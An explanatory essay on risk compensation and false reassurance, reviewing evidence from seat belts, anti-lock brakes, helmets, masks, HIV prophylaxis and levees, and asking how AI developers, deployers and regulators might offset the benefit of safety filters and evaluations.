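# Risk compensation and false reassurance from AI safety measures

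## What risk compensation is and how it could apply to AI

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risk because a safety measure has lowered the risk they face, or believe they face. Most of the research concerns drivers. For example, someone with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. The hypothesis is that people "use up" the added safety, as Hedlund put it in a survey for injury-prevention workers. False reassurance is a related problem in which a measure, test result or claim leads people to believe that something is safer than it is, so they stop checking. Both could affect the companies that build AI, the businesses and people who use it, and the governments that regulate it.

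A company might have a new AI model that is good enough at biology to help drug researchers, and perhaps also to help someone build a weapon, so it has kept the model in-house. Its engineers then build a filter that catches most dangerous requests, and the company releases the model months earlier than it had planned. The filter makes the new model safer, but without the filter the public would still be using an older and weaker model. The release therefore makes the world safer only if the filter removed more risk than the earlier release added, and tests of the filter measure only the risk it removed.

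*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, notes in passing that seat belts can lead to riskier driving and suggests by analogy that technical improvements to AI could have a similar effect on the people who operate it. *AI Safety* (2024) goes further with a thought experiment about a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up and is worse off. Risk compensation requires somebody to respond to a safety measure by choosing differently, but the climber never becomes less careful. The harm follows instead from the assumptions that failure is certain and that later failures are worse.

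### Models, safeguards and the people who decide

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "system" to mean one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, and defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction.

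A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely at a given capability and scale of use. Examples include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access. The definition holds capability and scale fixed because a developer may change them once the safeguard works. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

An evaluation tests what a system can do, what it is inclined to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. It changes what people believe about the system, and it can improve safety only through what they then do.

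A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Many of its promises are if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer must put stated safeguards in place before continuing work or release.

Safety measures could influence decisions by several groups. The developer decides whether to train a model and, within the law, when to release it and to whom. A hospital that builds the model into its own service decides which tasks to give it and how closely staff check the results. Legislators and regulators decide what to require of both. Developers and regulators sometimes use the same safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, to decide whether deployment should go ahead. A convincing safeguard could therefore affect several decisions at once, leading the developer to release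 sooner, the hospital to check less and the legislature to put off a law.

### Two theories of how people respond to safety

The idea of risk compensation dates back to at least 1938, when two researchers, quoted by Vrolix (2006) in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps only the same relative margin. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with first setting out the economic version in 1970, and Sam Peltzman with developing it more fully in 1975.

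Peltzman studied the safety features that the US government made compulsory in new cars in the 1960s. He assumed that drivers want safety but also want to arrive sooner or enjoy the drive, and he grouped these other wants as "driving intensity". More intensity means less safety, so each driver settles on a mix of the two.

Vrolix explains the argument with a graph that has driving intensity along the bottom and the driver's probability of death up the side. A line slopes upward from the origin because driving more intensely is more dangerous, and the driver sits at some point on it. A seat belt makes the line flatter because each degree of intensity now carries less risk of death. If the driver carries on as before, they drop straight down to the new line and get the full safety benefit the engineers predicted. Peltzman expected drivers to respond to the lower risk by driving more intensely,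 which would also move them to the right and leave them higher on the flatter line than the engineers predicted. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) describes this as regulation lowering the cost of an accident and thereby stimulating an offsetting response.

This reasoning doesn't determine how much less carefully the driver will drive. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* compares the effect to the law of demand: people buy more of something when its price falls, but not necessarily so much more that they spend more in total. In Peltzman's own data, the offset appeared large enough to leave the death rate unchanged, while *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that the engineering gains far outweighed it. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman called his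 original study primitive and said that critics accept the theory of an offsetting response but dispute its size.

Econlib's piece points out that driving faster is itself a benefit, if only because it saves time. Even when faster driving offsets much of a safety measure's effect, drivers may still consider themselves better off. Similarly, the company with the filter gives drug researchers a better model sooner, which is a benefit even if the world is no safer. Whether a measure reduces risk is therefore a separate question from whether it does good overall. The second question is harder to answer for AI than for driving, because much of the risk from a released model falls on people who had no say in the release.

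The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982) argues that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that the population is willing to accept, which Wilde called the target level of risk. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares the mechanism to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept. If the road feels safer than their target, they speed up or pay less attention, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Their combined actions produce an accident rate, which in turn affects the risk they perceive through news and experience. The target level of risk is like the thermostat's setting, so in this theory only changing the target has a lasting effect on the accident rate. Other changes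 affect it temporarily, as opening a window does the temperature of a heated room.

Under the theory, deaths from a particular activity can rise or fall. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. If only worry about their health holds smokers back, they smoke twice as many. Fewer people quit and more people start, so deaths from smoking rise. Those people then give up other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, so the overall death rate from lifestyle stays about the same.

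Both theories assume that people weigh advantages against disadvantages when deciding how much risk to accept, but they differ on what happens when a safety measure is introduced. In Peltzman's theory, a driver with a seat belt chooses a new balance between safety and other goals, and may well keep part of the improvement as lower risk. In Wilde's, the belt doesn't change the driver's target level of risk, so the driver keeps adjusting until the improvement is gone. According to Vrolix, Wilde's theory therefore predicts that virtually none of the safety gain survives, while Peltzman's makes no prediction about how much does.

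Wilde's theory also predicts that a safety measure can change the accident rate while people are still misjudging its effect, but that the rate should return to its earlier level once they have learned. His standard example was Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, presumably because drivers were nervous, and returned to their earlier levels within about a year. The two theories also have different policy implications. On Peltzman's account, any safety device might be worth having, depending on how much people change their behavior in response, whereas on Wilde's, lasting improvements come only from changing what people want, for instance by rewarding drivers who avoid accidents.

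Few traffic researchers accept the strong version, Wilde's homeostasis theory, which requires changes in behaviour to cancel every safety gain. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) reviewed two dozen comparisons of expected and actual safety changes. The results ranged from larger gains than expected to measures that made things worse, which does not fit the theory. Evans also pointed out that US traffic deaths per unit of distance were over 900 percent higher in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde's theory measures risk by time spent driving, but converting to that unit would not remove so large a difference. The evidence for compensation itself does not depend on this dispute. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes compensation, an observable pattern in which one behaviour lowers a risk and prompts another that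 raises it, from homeostasis, a guess about the mental process behind that pattern.

Companies may fit Wilde's theory better than drivers do. Vrolix reports the complaint that nobody knew how to measure a driver's target level of risk, but a developer can write its target down. For example, it could adopt a fixed risk tolerance by releasing a model whenever the estimated residual risk falls below a set threshold. As long as that threshold is what holds the company back, every safety gain goes into speed, capability or wider release. The policy then produces a complete offset without any psychological mechanism for keeping risk constant. In economic models, a developer that simply weighs the benefits of capability against the risk can also offset a safety gain fully, or more than fully. But if a company is already releasing everything it can build as fast as it can build it, it has no restraint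 left to relax, so a new safeguard reduces risk without any offset.

### Risk compensation and the problems people confuse it with

People can compensate for risk without misjudging it. In an example from Econlib's piece, a father driving at about 65 to 70 miles an hour let his daughter, who was about seven, unfasten her seat belt to reach for a book, and he slowed to 55 while she did it. The parents understood the danger and adjusted to it. A driver who speeds up when everyone is buckled in can understand the risk just as well, and so can a company that builds a good filter, measures it accurately, and decides that the filter makes the risk of releasing a stronger model acceptable.

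False reassurance requires a mistaken belief about safety. Evans describes a large study in which cars struck about twice as many pedestrians at painted crossings as at unpainted ones, after adjusting for how many people used each kind. Evans thinks the paint probably made pedestrians feel safer than the behaviour of approaching drivers justified. An AI equivalent would be an evaluation that misses a model's hacking ability because the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. If a government agency then takes the result as evidence that the ability is absent and cancels its own tests, the model remains just as dangerous, but fewer people are testing it.

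Risk compensation and false reassurance often occur together, and then the damage is worse. Vrolix describes a model by the researcher Klebelsberg in which traffic safety falls whenever people's sense of safety rises by more than their actual safety. A developer that overrates its filter, and therefore releases a stronger model, takes on more risk without the protection it expected. The distinction still matters in practice, because better testing would correct the developer's overestimate of its filter but would not stop a developer that knows its residual risk precisely and chooses to keep it at that level.

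Crowding out is a change in who does the safety work. Suppose a government institute starts testing new models for dangerous biological knowledge, and a developer responds by shrinking its own biology testing team. The developer has not built a stronger model or released it earlier, so this is not risk compensation. Total testing has still risen, but by less than the amount the institute added.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a fully covered driver has less reason to avoid denting the car. Insurance moves the loss to another party, whereas a seat belt makes the loss less likely. For AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign that the major developers would be too poor to pay damages. It focuses more on harms for which they would never have to pay. When many AI agents (systems that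 carry out tasks on their own) interact, it may be very hard to show whose agent caused a harm. Without changes to liability law, a developer is unlikely to be held responsible for various harms of this kind, and a developer that expects others to bear those losses has less reason to prevent them.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) calls moral hazard and risk compensation the same effect under two names, one from economics and one from safety engineering, but its own example shows why they are worth separating. If software can easily undo an AI agent's mistakes, developers may lower the standard for how closely an action must match what the user intended, so that the agent interrupts the user less often. Lowering the standard because mistakes now do less damage is risk compensation. The paper also notes that the developer benefits from the shortcut while others bear the burden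 of undoing the mistakes, which is moral hazard. If the developer had to bear that burden, the moral hazard would go away, but the developer might still lower the standard somewhat because mistakes would still do less damage than before.

### How much of the gain is lost

The useful question about any measure is how much of its benefit survives the response to it. The offset fraction is the share of the expected safety gain that changed behaviour cancels:

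offset fraction = (expected gain − actual gain) ÷ expected gain

Suppose a measure halves the risk of a crash per mile, and drivers then behave 30 percent more dangerously. Risk falls to 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 of its old level, a reduction of 0.35 instead of the expected 0.5. The change in behaviour has cancelled 0.15 of the expected reduction, so the offset fraction is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. Drivers would have to behave twice as dangerously as before for a full offset, which is a fraction of 1. If they behaved more dangerously than that, the fraction would exceed 1 and the measure would backfire, leaving risk higher than it was originally.

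Evans uses an equivalent formula, in which the actual change in safety equals the expected change multiplied by (1 + *f*), where *f* is the offset fraction with its sign reversed (−0.3 here). The offset fraction can also be negative, if people become more careful. Evans thought that fastening a seat belt might make some drivers more careful by reminding them that crashes happen.

In the worked case the offset fraction happens to equal the 30 percent change in behaviour, but only because the measure cuts risk by exactly half. If a measure cuts risk by a share *e*, and people then behave more dangerously by a share *b*, the offset fraction is *b*(1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. The same 30 percent change in behaviour does very different things to weak and strong measures:

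| Measure cuts risk by | Risk after behaviour becomes 30% more dangerous (old level = 1) | Offset fraction | How dangerous behaviour must become for a full offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 | 2.7 | 1.11 times as dangerous |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.3 | 2 times as dangerous |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 10 times as dangerous |

On the road, riskier driving can easily cancel a modest safety improvement that everyone notices. A very effective improvement is harder to cancel, because few people could drive ten times as dangerously even if they tried. Software has no such limit. A developer whose filter stops 90 percent of harmful uses could offer the model to ten times as many people, and if the new users are like the old ones, the number of harmful uses would return to its original level.

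The offset fraction also depends on the unit used to measure risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that accidents per kilometre fell greatly over the twentieth century, while accidents per head of population showed no downward trend once periods of high unemployment are taken into account. People travelled much more. If the drivers in the worked case also doubled their mileage, their risk per mile would still be 0.65 times its old level, but their total risk would be 1.3 times its old level. The offset fraction would be 0.3 per mile and 1.6 overall. Likewise, a developer's report that harm per request has fallen can be true even when total harm has risen.

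The fraction is undefined for a measure that does nothing, because there is no safety gain to cancel and the formula divides by zero. If people are falsely reassured by such a measure, any extra risk they take because of it is a net increase in risk.

No one can work out the fraction in advance from theory either. Evans thought researchers could learn the size of the response only by observing it after a measure is in use, and usually with great difficulty. Road researchers can count crashes, but there is no such record for the worst harms people fear from AI, so the best evidence on the size of offsets comes from fields where researchers have been able to measure them.

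## What studies of drivers, cyclists and patients found

The best way to measure risk compensation is to give a safety measure to some people at random, withhold it from others, and compare how both groups behave and how often they are harmed. Researchers have rarely managed this. Most compare a country before and after a new law, or people who bought a safer car with people who did not. These comparisons can make safety equipment look better than it is, because cautious people are more likely to buy it, or worse, because people in danger have more reason to use it.

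### Car safety rules and seat-belt laws

Using US accident data from 1947 to 1972, Peltzman estimated how the death rate had depended on income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and a few other factors before the government regulated car design. He then projected what the rate would have been without the rules. The actual rate was about the same, so he concluded that changes in driving had fully offset the rules' safety benefits. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, which would be expected if better-protected drivers had become more reckless.

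The weakness is that the result depends entirely on the projection. Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and accounted for other changes, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. Vrolix reports that they still found some sign of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

Seat-belt laws allow a sharper test because a belt cannot protect a pedestrian. If pedestrian deaths rise after a belt law, a likely reason is that people are driving less carefully. Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983, and Parliament asked the statisticians Harvey and Durbin to examine the results. In their monthly figures for 1969 to 1984, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent after the law, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about attributing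 these increases to belts, because the law took effect everywhere at once and they had no unaffected region for comparison.

American states passed seat belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, did this for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and also had data on how many people actually wore belts. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths would make belts appear to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. They think skipping this step led earlier researchers to find compensation.

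One study found that seat belts saved lives inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Its main weakness is that only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars, compared with about 35,000 inside, so it could have missed a modest rise in deaths outside.

Belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government had estimated 5,536. If the government's figure is the expected gain, the offset fraction is between 0.46 and 0.73. But if belted drivers had driven less carefully, more pedestrians should have died too, and Cohen and Einav detected no such increase. The government's estimate may have been too high, and an offset fraction is only as accurate as the estimate of what would have happened if nobody had changed their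 behaviour.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths inside cars fell by 5 to 9 percent. Their main estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside cars. When they weighted states by population, however, most versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after states toughened an existing law. Some compensation is therefore still possible, but it would have to be small enough to appear in only some versions of the analysis.

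Small experiments suggest that people drive faster when they first put on a seat belt. Vrolix describes one by Streff and Geller in which people who had driven a go-kart around a track without a belt went faster after putting one on. In the Netherlands, Janssen had people who normally did not wear belts put them on for a 105-kilometre motorway drive, and they also drove faster. New belt wearers in his follow-up study continued to drive faster and were more inclined to follow other cars closely. These experiments measured driving, not crashes, so their results are compatible with belt laws saving many lives.

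### Brakes, stability control and warning systems

The strongest evidence of a large offset comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*, 1994). They chose these brakes because few cars had them yet and tests had shown they worked well.

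According to Vrolix, the cabs were identical except that some had anti-lock brakes. Those cabs had slightly more accidents, though the difference could have been chance. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, strayed more within their lanes and more often got into situations where someone had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. Over a further year the two groups had similar numbers of accidents, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

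Taken at face value, this result implies an offset fraction of about 1. The estimate comes from taxi drivers in one city, who may have had more to gain from hurrying than most people, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Other studies support the result, however. In an observational study in Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the airport road and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others.

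Crash records also show that a safety gain can disappear for other reasons. Evans and his colleague Gerrish studied two-car crashes in five American states, and Vrolix reports their results. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind, probably because the driver behind, with ordinary brakes, could not stop as quickly. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 percent more likely to hit a moving car ahead, which Evans and Gerrish took as a sign that their drivers went faster or followed more closely.

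Some drivers may also have been unable to use the brakes properly. The British research organisation TRL found more accidents among women and older men driving cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that something about the design kept them from benefiting, even when they knew how it worked. One possible reason was that younger men are physically stronger. If that is right, some of the expected safety benefit was missing because these drivers couldn't use the brakes effectively, rather than because they took more risks.

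Two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, offer evidence of risk compensation. Sobel and Nesbit found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, and Pope and Tollison found more crashes after the series made head and neck restraints compulsory. Racing has unusually good crash records, but its drivers compete for a living and are rewarded for taking risks, so they have an especially strong motive to drive faster when their cars are safer.

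*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) used police records for 2.6 million Israeli cars in 2018 to study three systems that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or come near a pedestrian. Among car models prone to speeding tickets, those with one of the systems had roughly 11 to 14 percent more tickets, after the researchers adjusted for the number of cars, the distance they travelled and the type of car.

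The researchers then added parking tickets to the analysis as a sign that a car model's drivers tend to break rules. The link between warning systems and speeding now held only for models with parking tickets, and it was stronger for models with more of them. This could mean that only rule-breakers compensate. But the data describe car models, not individual drivers, and people who like to drive fast may choose different cars. A model's parking tickets may also partly reflect where people drive it. Because the study counted speeding tickets, not crashes, it cannot give an offset fraction.

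Electronic stability control has done far better than anti-lock brakes. It detects when a car is starting to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring it back on course. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) found average reductions of 38 to 75 percent in the crashes the system is meant to prevent, such as rollovers and cars running off the road. The results varied a great deal, even within a single American study, in which the number of passenger cars running off the road fell by 28 percent in Florida and 53 percent in Illinois.

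Af Wåhlberg and Dorn suspect that the true benefit is smaller. Most researchers did not know how far the cars had travelled, so they used the number of crashes of another kind, usually rear-end collisions, as a stand-in for distance. Suppose cars with stability control have 50 rollovers and 100 rear-end collisions, and cars without it have 100 of each. The ratio is half as high with stability control, so researchers report a 50 percent reduction in rollovers.

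Now suppose stability control also makes drivers more reckless, so that they run into the car ahead more often and have 125 rear-end collisions. The same 50 rollovers now look like a 60 percent reduction, so compensation has made the device look better. This can happen only if researchers count the cars that hit as well as the cars that are hit. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn found that researchers did so in some studies, and that in others it was unclear. Even so, an offset fraction near 1 is hard to reconcile with reductions this large across so many studies.

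### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies on whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of helmet laws often argue. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same British laboratory, supported it.

The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Eight of the studies were surveys and eight used crash records, and most of these could show only that helmet wearers differ from other cyclists. In ten of the 23 studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely, for example by being less likely to ride drunk. But careful people may be more likely to wear helmets, which could hide a small increase in risk-taking by each person who puts one on.

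Three experiments avoid this problem by observing the same cyclists with and without a helmet. The review counts all three as evidence against compensation, but one is open to dispute. In that experiment, cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while those who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that slowing down without a helmet does not show that putting one on makes people speed up. Their logic is sound, but the result suggests that regular wearers adjust their speed to how protected they feel.

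The two supportive studies are weak evidence about cyclists. In one, which measured drivers' behaviour rather than the cyclist's, Ian Walker found that passing drivers came closer to his bicycle when he wore a helmet. A later re-analysis, co-written by one of the review's authors, found that the effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at whether drivers passed within one metre.

In the other study, a laboratory experiment titled *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) attached an eye-tracking device to either a helmet or a baseball cap and told people that the headgear was only there to hold it. People wearing the helmet took more risks on a computer task that involved inflating a balloon. The helmet offered no protection in this task, so Gamble and Walker suggested that it had unconsciously reminded them of safety. That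 would be a different process from deciding that cycling has become less dangerous.

### Face masks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some health officials worried that people in masks would stop keeping their distance. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to compare American counties in the two weeks before and after mask orders. People spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after the orders, a drop of roughly 2 to 4 percent, and made more trips to restaurants.

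Yan and colleagues adjusted for the reopening of businesses and for people growing tired of staying at home. But other things were also changing when places issued mask orders, and comparisons between neighbouring states did not all give the same result. The study also did not measure infections. Someone who goes out for an extra 20 minutes in a mask may still be safer than before, and the researchers said they did not know whether transmission would rise or fall.

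For *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* (2022), Liebst, Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues watched security camera footage of 383 people in an Amsterdam street, about half of them masked. People in masks were no more likely than the others to come within 1.5 metres of a stranger. The researchers then studied a local experiment in which Amsterdam and Rotterdam required masks in some busy streets but not in similar ones. In the streets with the rule, the share of people wearing masks rose from 3 to 39 percent, but people kept the same distance as before and the streets became no more crowded.

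These results do not necessarily conflict. Yan and colleagues measured whether people went out, while the Dutch team mostly measured what people did once they were out. The Dutch team also studied crowded outdoor streets, where people may have little choice about how close they get to others. In their data, crowding predicted close encounters far better than masks did.

In Paris in 2021, Aranguren and colleagues had assistants ask more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions, sometimes wearing a mask and sometimes not. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the assistant wore a mask. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, masks reduced the distance by 12 to 18 percent, and the reduction was largest among those who thought the mask did most to lower their risk.

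The team then put their results into a mathematical model of infection. They assumed that a mask only halves the risk and that people stand 15 centimetres closer, the largest effect their data could plausibly support. Even then, the mask reduced the risk more than standing closer increased it. But the calculation covers a single conversation, so it leaves out the possibility that people have more conversations because they feel protected, which is closer to what Yan and colleagues found.

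Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. Results varied with the method. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people came closer to someone in a mask, but in five of six experiments in public places they kept the same distance or a greater one. The experiments in public places deserve more weight because laboratory participants could not be infected by a virtual stranger.

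One of the laboratory studies also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue. People kept their usual distance from someone in a mask and stood farther from someone without one. A researcher who compared only the masked and unmasked conditions would have concluded that masks make people stand closer.

### Drugs that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Critics feared that people taking it would stop using condoms. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) argue that this fear has held back a very effective treatment. They openly advocate PrEP, but they also report evidence that its users change their behaviour.

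One review found that PrEP protected people against HIV in every group studied, with no sign that they used condoms less or had more sexual partners. Participants had also received counselling, which may have made them more careful. A later review of studies in which people knew they were taking the drug found signs of less condom use, perhaps only among men who already had sex without condoms. About half of the 41 participants interviewed in a British study said they were taking more risks.

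Ordinary drug trials are badly suited to measuring risk compensation. Participants who don't know whether they have the drug or a dummy pill have less reason to relax, so researchers can measure the drug's medical effect accurately and still learn little about how people will behave once they trust it. To isolate compensation, researchers would have to persuade one group that it was protected and another that it was not, and compare their behavior, but doing that with HIV would be unethical.

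The size of the offset also depends on which diseases are counted. PrEP does not protect against syphilis or gonorrhoea, so less condom use can increase those infections even as HIV infections fall. Several studies have reported such increases, although PrEP patients get tested more often, which uncovers infections that would otherwise be missed. Rojas Castro and colleagues found no evidence that changes in behaviour had undermined PrEP's protection against HIV itself.

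### When people compensate

Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation likely, which Vrolix sets out. People have to notice the safety measure. It has to affect them, either by changing how they do something or by making them feel safer. They need a motive to behave differently, such as getting somewhere sooner. And they need enough control over their behaviour to change it. The evidence fits these conditions fairly well:

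| Measure | Do people notice it? | Does it affect them? | Do they have a motive? | Do they have control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | Yes | Strongly: braking is easier | Yes | Yes | Little or no overall gain in several studies |
| Seat belts | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Most studies with good comparisons find little offset |
| Stability control | Seldom | Only in a skid | Yes | Yes | Large gain, of uncertain size |
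| Bicycle helmets | Yes | Slightly | Some | Yes | Little sign of compensation |
| Masks | Yes | Some people feel safer | Yes | Less in a crowd | Mixed, and partial where found |
| PrEP | Yes | Strongly: less fear of HIV | Yes | Mostly | Some change in behaviour, but HIV protection survives |

Belts and helmets show that people can notice a safety measure without taking more risks. A driver can feel a belt all day, but it does not help the car stop or turn. Vrolix cites several researchers who found more compensation for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment that reduces injuries. Lund and O'Neill's explanation was that drivers feel the effect of better brakes every time they use them, but get no feedback from an airbag until they crash.

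PrEP meets all four of Hedlund's conditions but still keeps most of its benefit, because it is so effective that some extra risk-taking cancels little of the gain. The conditions concern whether people change their behaviour, not how much of the benefit they lose by doing so. They are also vague enough that two people could rate the same measure differently, particularly on how much it "affects" someone. They are more useful for deciding where to look for compensation than for predicting its size.

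### Why slow adaptation is hard to detect

People may need years to learn what a safety measure allows them to do. A driver notices better brakes at the first few red lights, but may drive for a long time before stability control first prevents a skid. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn point out that the usual studies would miss such a gradual change in driving. If drivers do change this slowly, early studies overstate the lasting benefit.

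Suppose a device cuts crashes by 40 percent, but its users then drive 2 percent more dangerously each year. After ten years their crash risk is 0.6 × 1.02^10, or about 0.73 of its original level, so about a third of the expected gain is lost. Researchers would struggle to detect a 2 percent change in any one year, because fuel prices, new roads and the weather also affect the number of crashes.

Waiting longer eventually leaves researchers without a good comparison group, just when any slow adaptation would be largest. Once nearly every new car has the device, the cars without it are old, and their owners may differ from other drivers in many ways. Drivers may also carry new habits into cars that lack the device, so comparing the two groups would understate the adaptation.

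Early results can also overstate a lasting effect, because people sometimes react strongly to something new and then return to normal, as Swedish drivers did after the country switched sides of the road. The mask study by Yan and colleagues covered only two weeks after each order, so it cannot show whether people kept going out more.

Seat-belt laws provide one of the few long-term checks on risk compensation. In one of the analyses by Anderson and colleagues, deaths inside cars were about 5 percent lower in the year a strict law took effect and about 9 percent lower after four or more years, with no increase in deaths outside cars. If drivers had slowly compensated, we would expect the benefit to shrink, though growing belt use may have hidden some compensation. The analysis also combines all the years after the fourth, so it cannot show the effect in a particular later year, such as the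 fifteenth. Still, the results are good evidence against the idea that the benefit of belts gradually disappears.

### How large the offset usually is

Few of these studies measured an offset fraction directly, so any overall figure is a judgement. The fraction is probably well below half for everyday protective equipment and probably close to zero for bicycle helmets. Partial compensation is common enough that researchers should look for it, especially in experiments that observe people just after they gain some protection. Complete compensation is rare. Anti-lock brakes are the best-supported case, but some of the missing benefit may have other causes.

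People are likely to offset much of a safety measure's benefit by taking more risk when the measure immediately makes a risky activity easier or more rewarding, and when its protection is modest enough for a realistic change in behaviour to cancel it. In this respect, a filter that allows an AI developer to release a stronger model is more like better brakes than a seat belt. The developer knows the filter is there, benefits from releasing sooner and controls the release date.

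The average offset can also be small even when the offset in a small group is large. If the warning systems really caused the Israeli results, most drivers did not speed up, and the extra speeding came from those who were already inclined to break the rules.

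## How organisations and governments respond to protection

Most drivers never work out how much safer their brakes make them, but organisations can pay people to calculate the effect of a protection and then plan around it. A property company can borrow money to build on land that a new flood bank protects, and a mine owner with safety lamps can open a seam that was too dangerous to work by candlelight. Both have competitors who will take the opportunity if they don't, and both can leave much of the danger to other people, such as the families who buy the houses or the miners who go underground. AI developers also calculate, compete, invest years ahead and expose outsiders to risk, so they may respond to a safeguard more as these organisations do than as a driver does. The evidence on organisations is less clear, though, because nobody assigns flood banks or mines at random.

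### The levee effect

A levee is a bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river off the land beside it. The levee effect occurs when a levee stops ordinary floods and people then build more on the land behind it, leaving more to be destroyed if a rare flood overtops or breaks the levee.

Suppose a town floods once every 20 years and each flood does $100 million of damage, an average of $5 million a year. A levee cuts floods to one every 100 years, so the average falls to $1 million. If the value of the buildings behind the levee then triples, each flood does $300 million of damage and the average rises to $3 million. The town expected to save $4 million a year but saves $2 million, so half the expected saving is lost (an offset fraction of 0.5). The town is still better off on average, but each flood does three times as much damage as before.

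The American geographer Gilbert White raised the problem in his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*. As the US Army Corps of Engineers summarises his work, flood defences sometimes fail, and they can increase the damage when unsuspecting people risk lives and money on the land behind them. White later led a team that reviewed the period since 1936, when the federal government greatly expanded flood control. The team found that average yearly flood losses had kept rising despite $4 billion of spending, according to *Resources*' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, called this kind of result the safe development paradox. He argued that federal efforts to make hazardous places safer had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses.

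Rising losses alone are weak evidence, because the country was growing and had more to lose every year. Later researchers therefore compared places with and without levees. Georgic and Klaiber (2022) found in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees raised the rate of housebuilding by more than 50 percent relative to areas without them. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

That figure is a rate of new building, so the damage a flood can do grows much more slowly. If a town would have grown by 20 percent over some period and grows by 30 percent instead, it has about 8 percent more to lose. With the levee in the example above, that would cancel only about 2 percent of the benefit. The share would be larger with a weaker levee or a faster-growing town.

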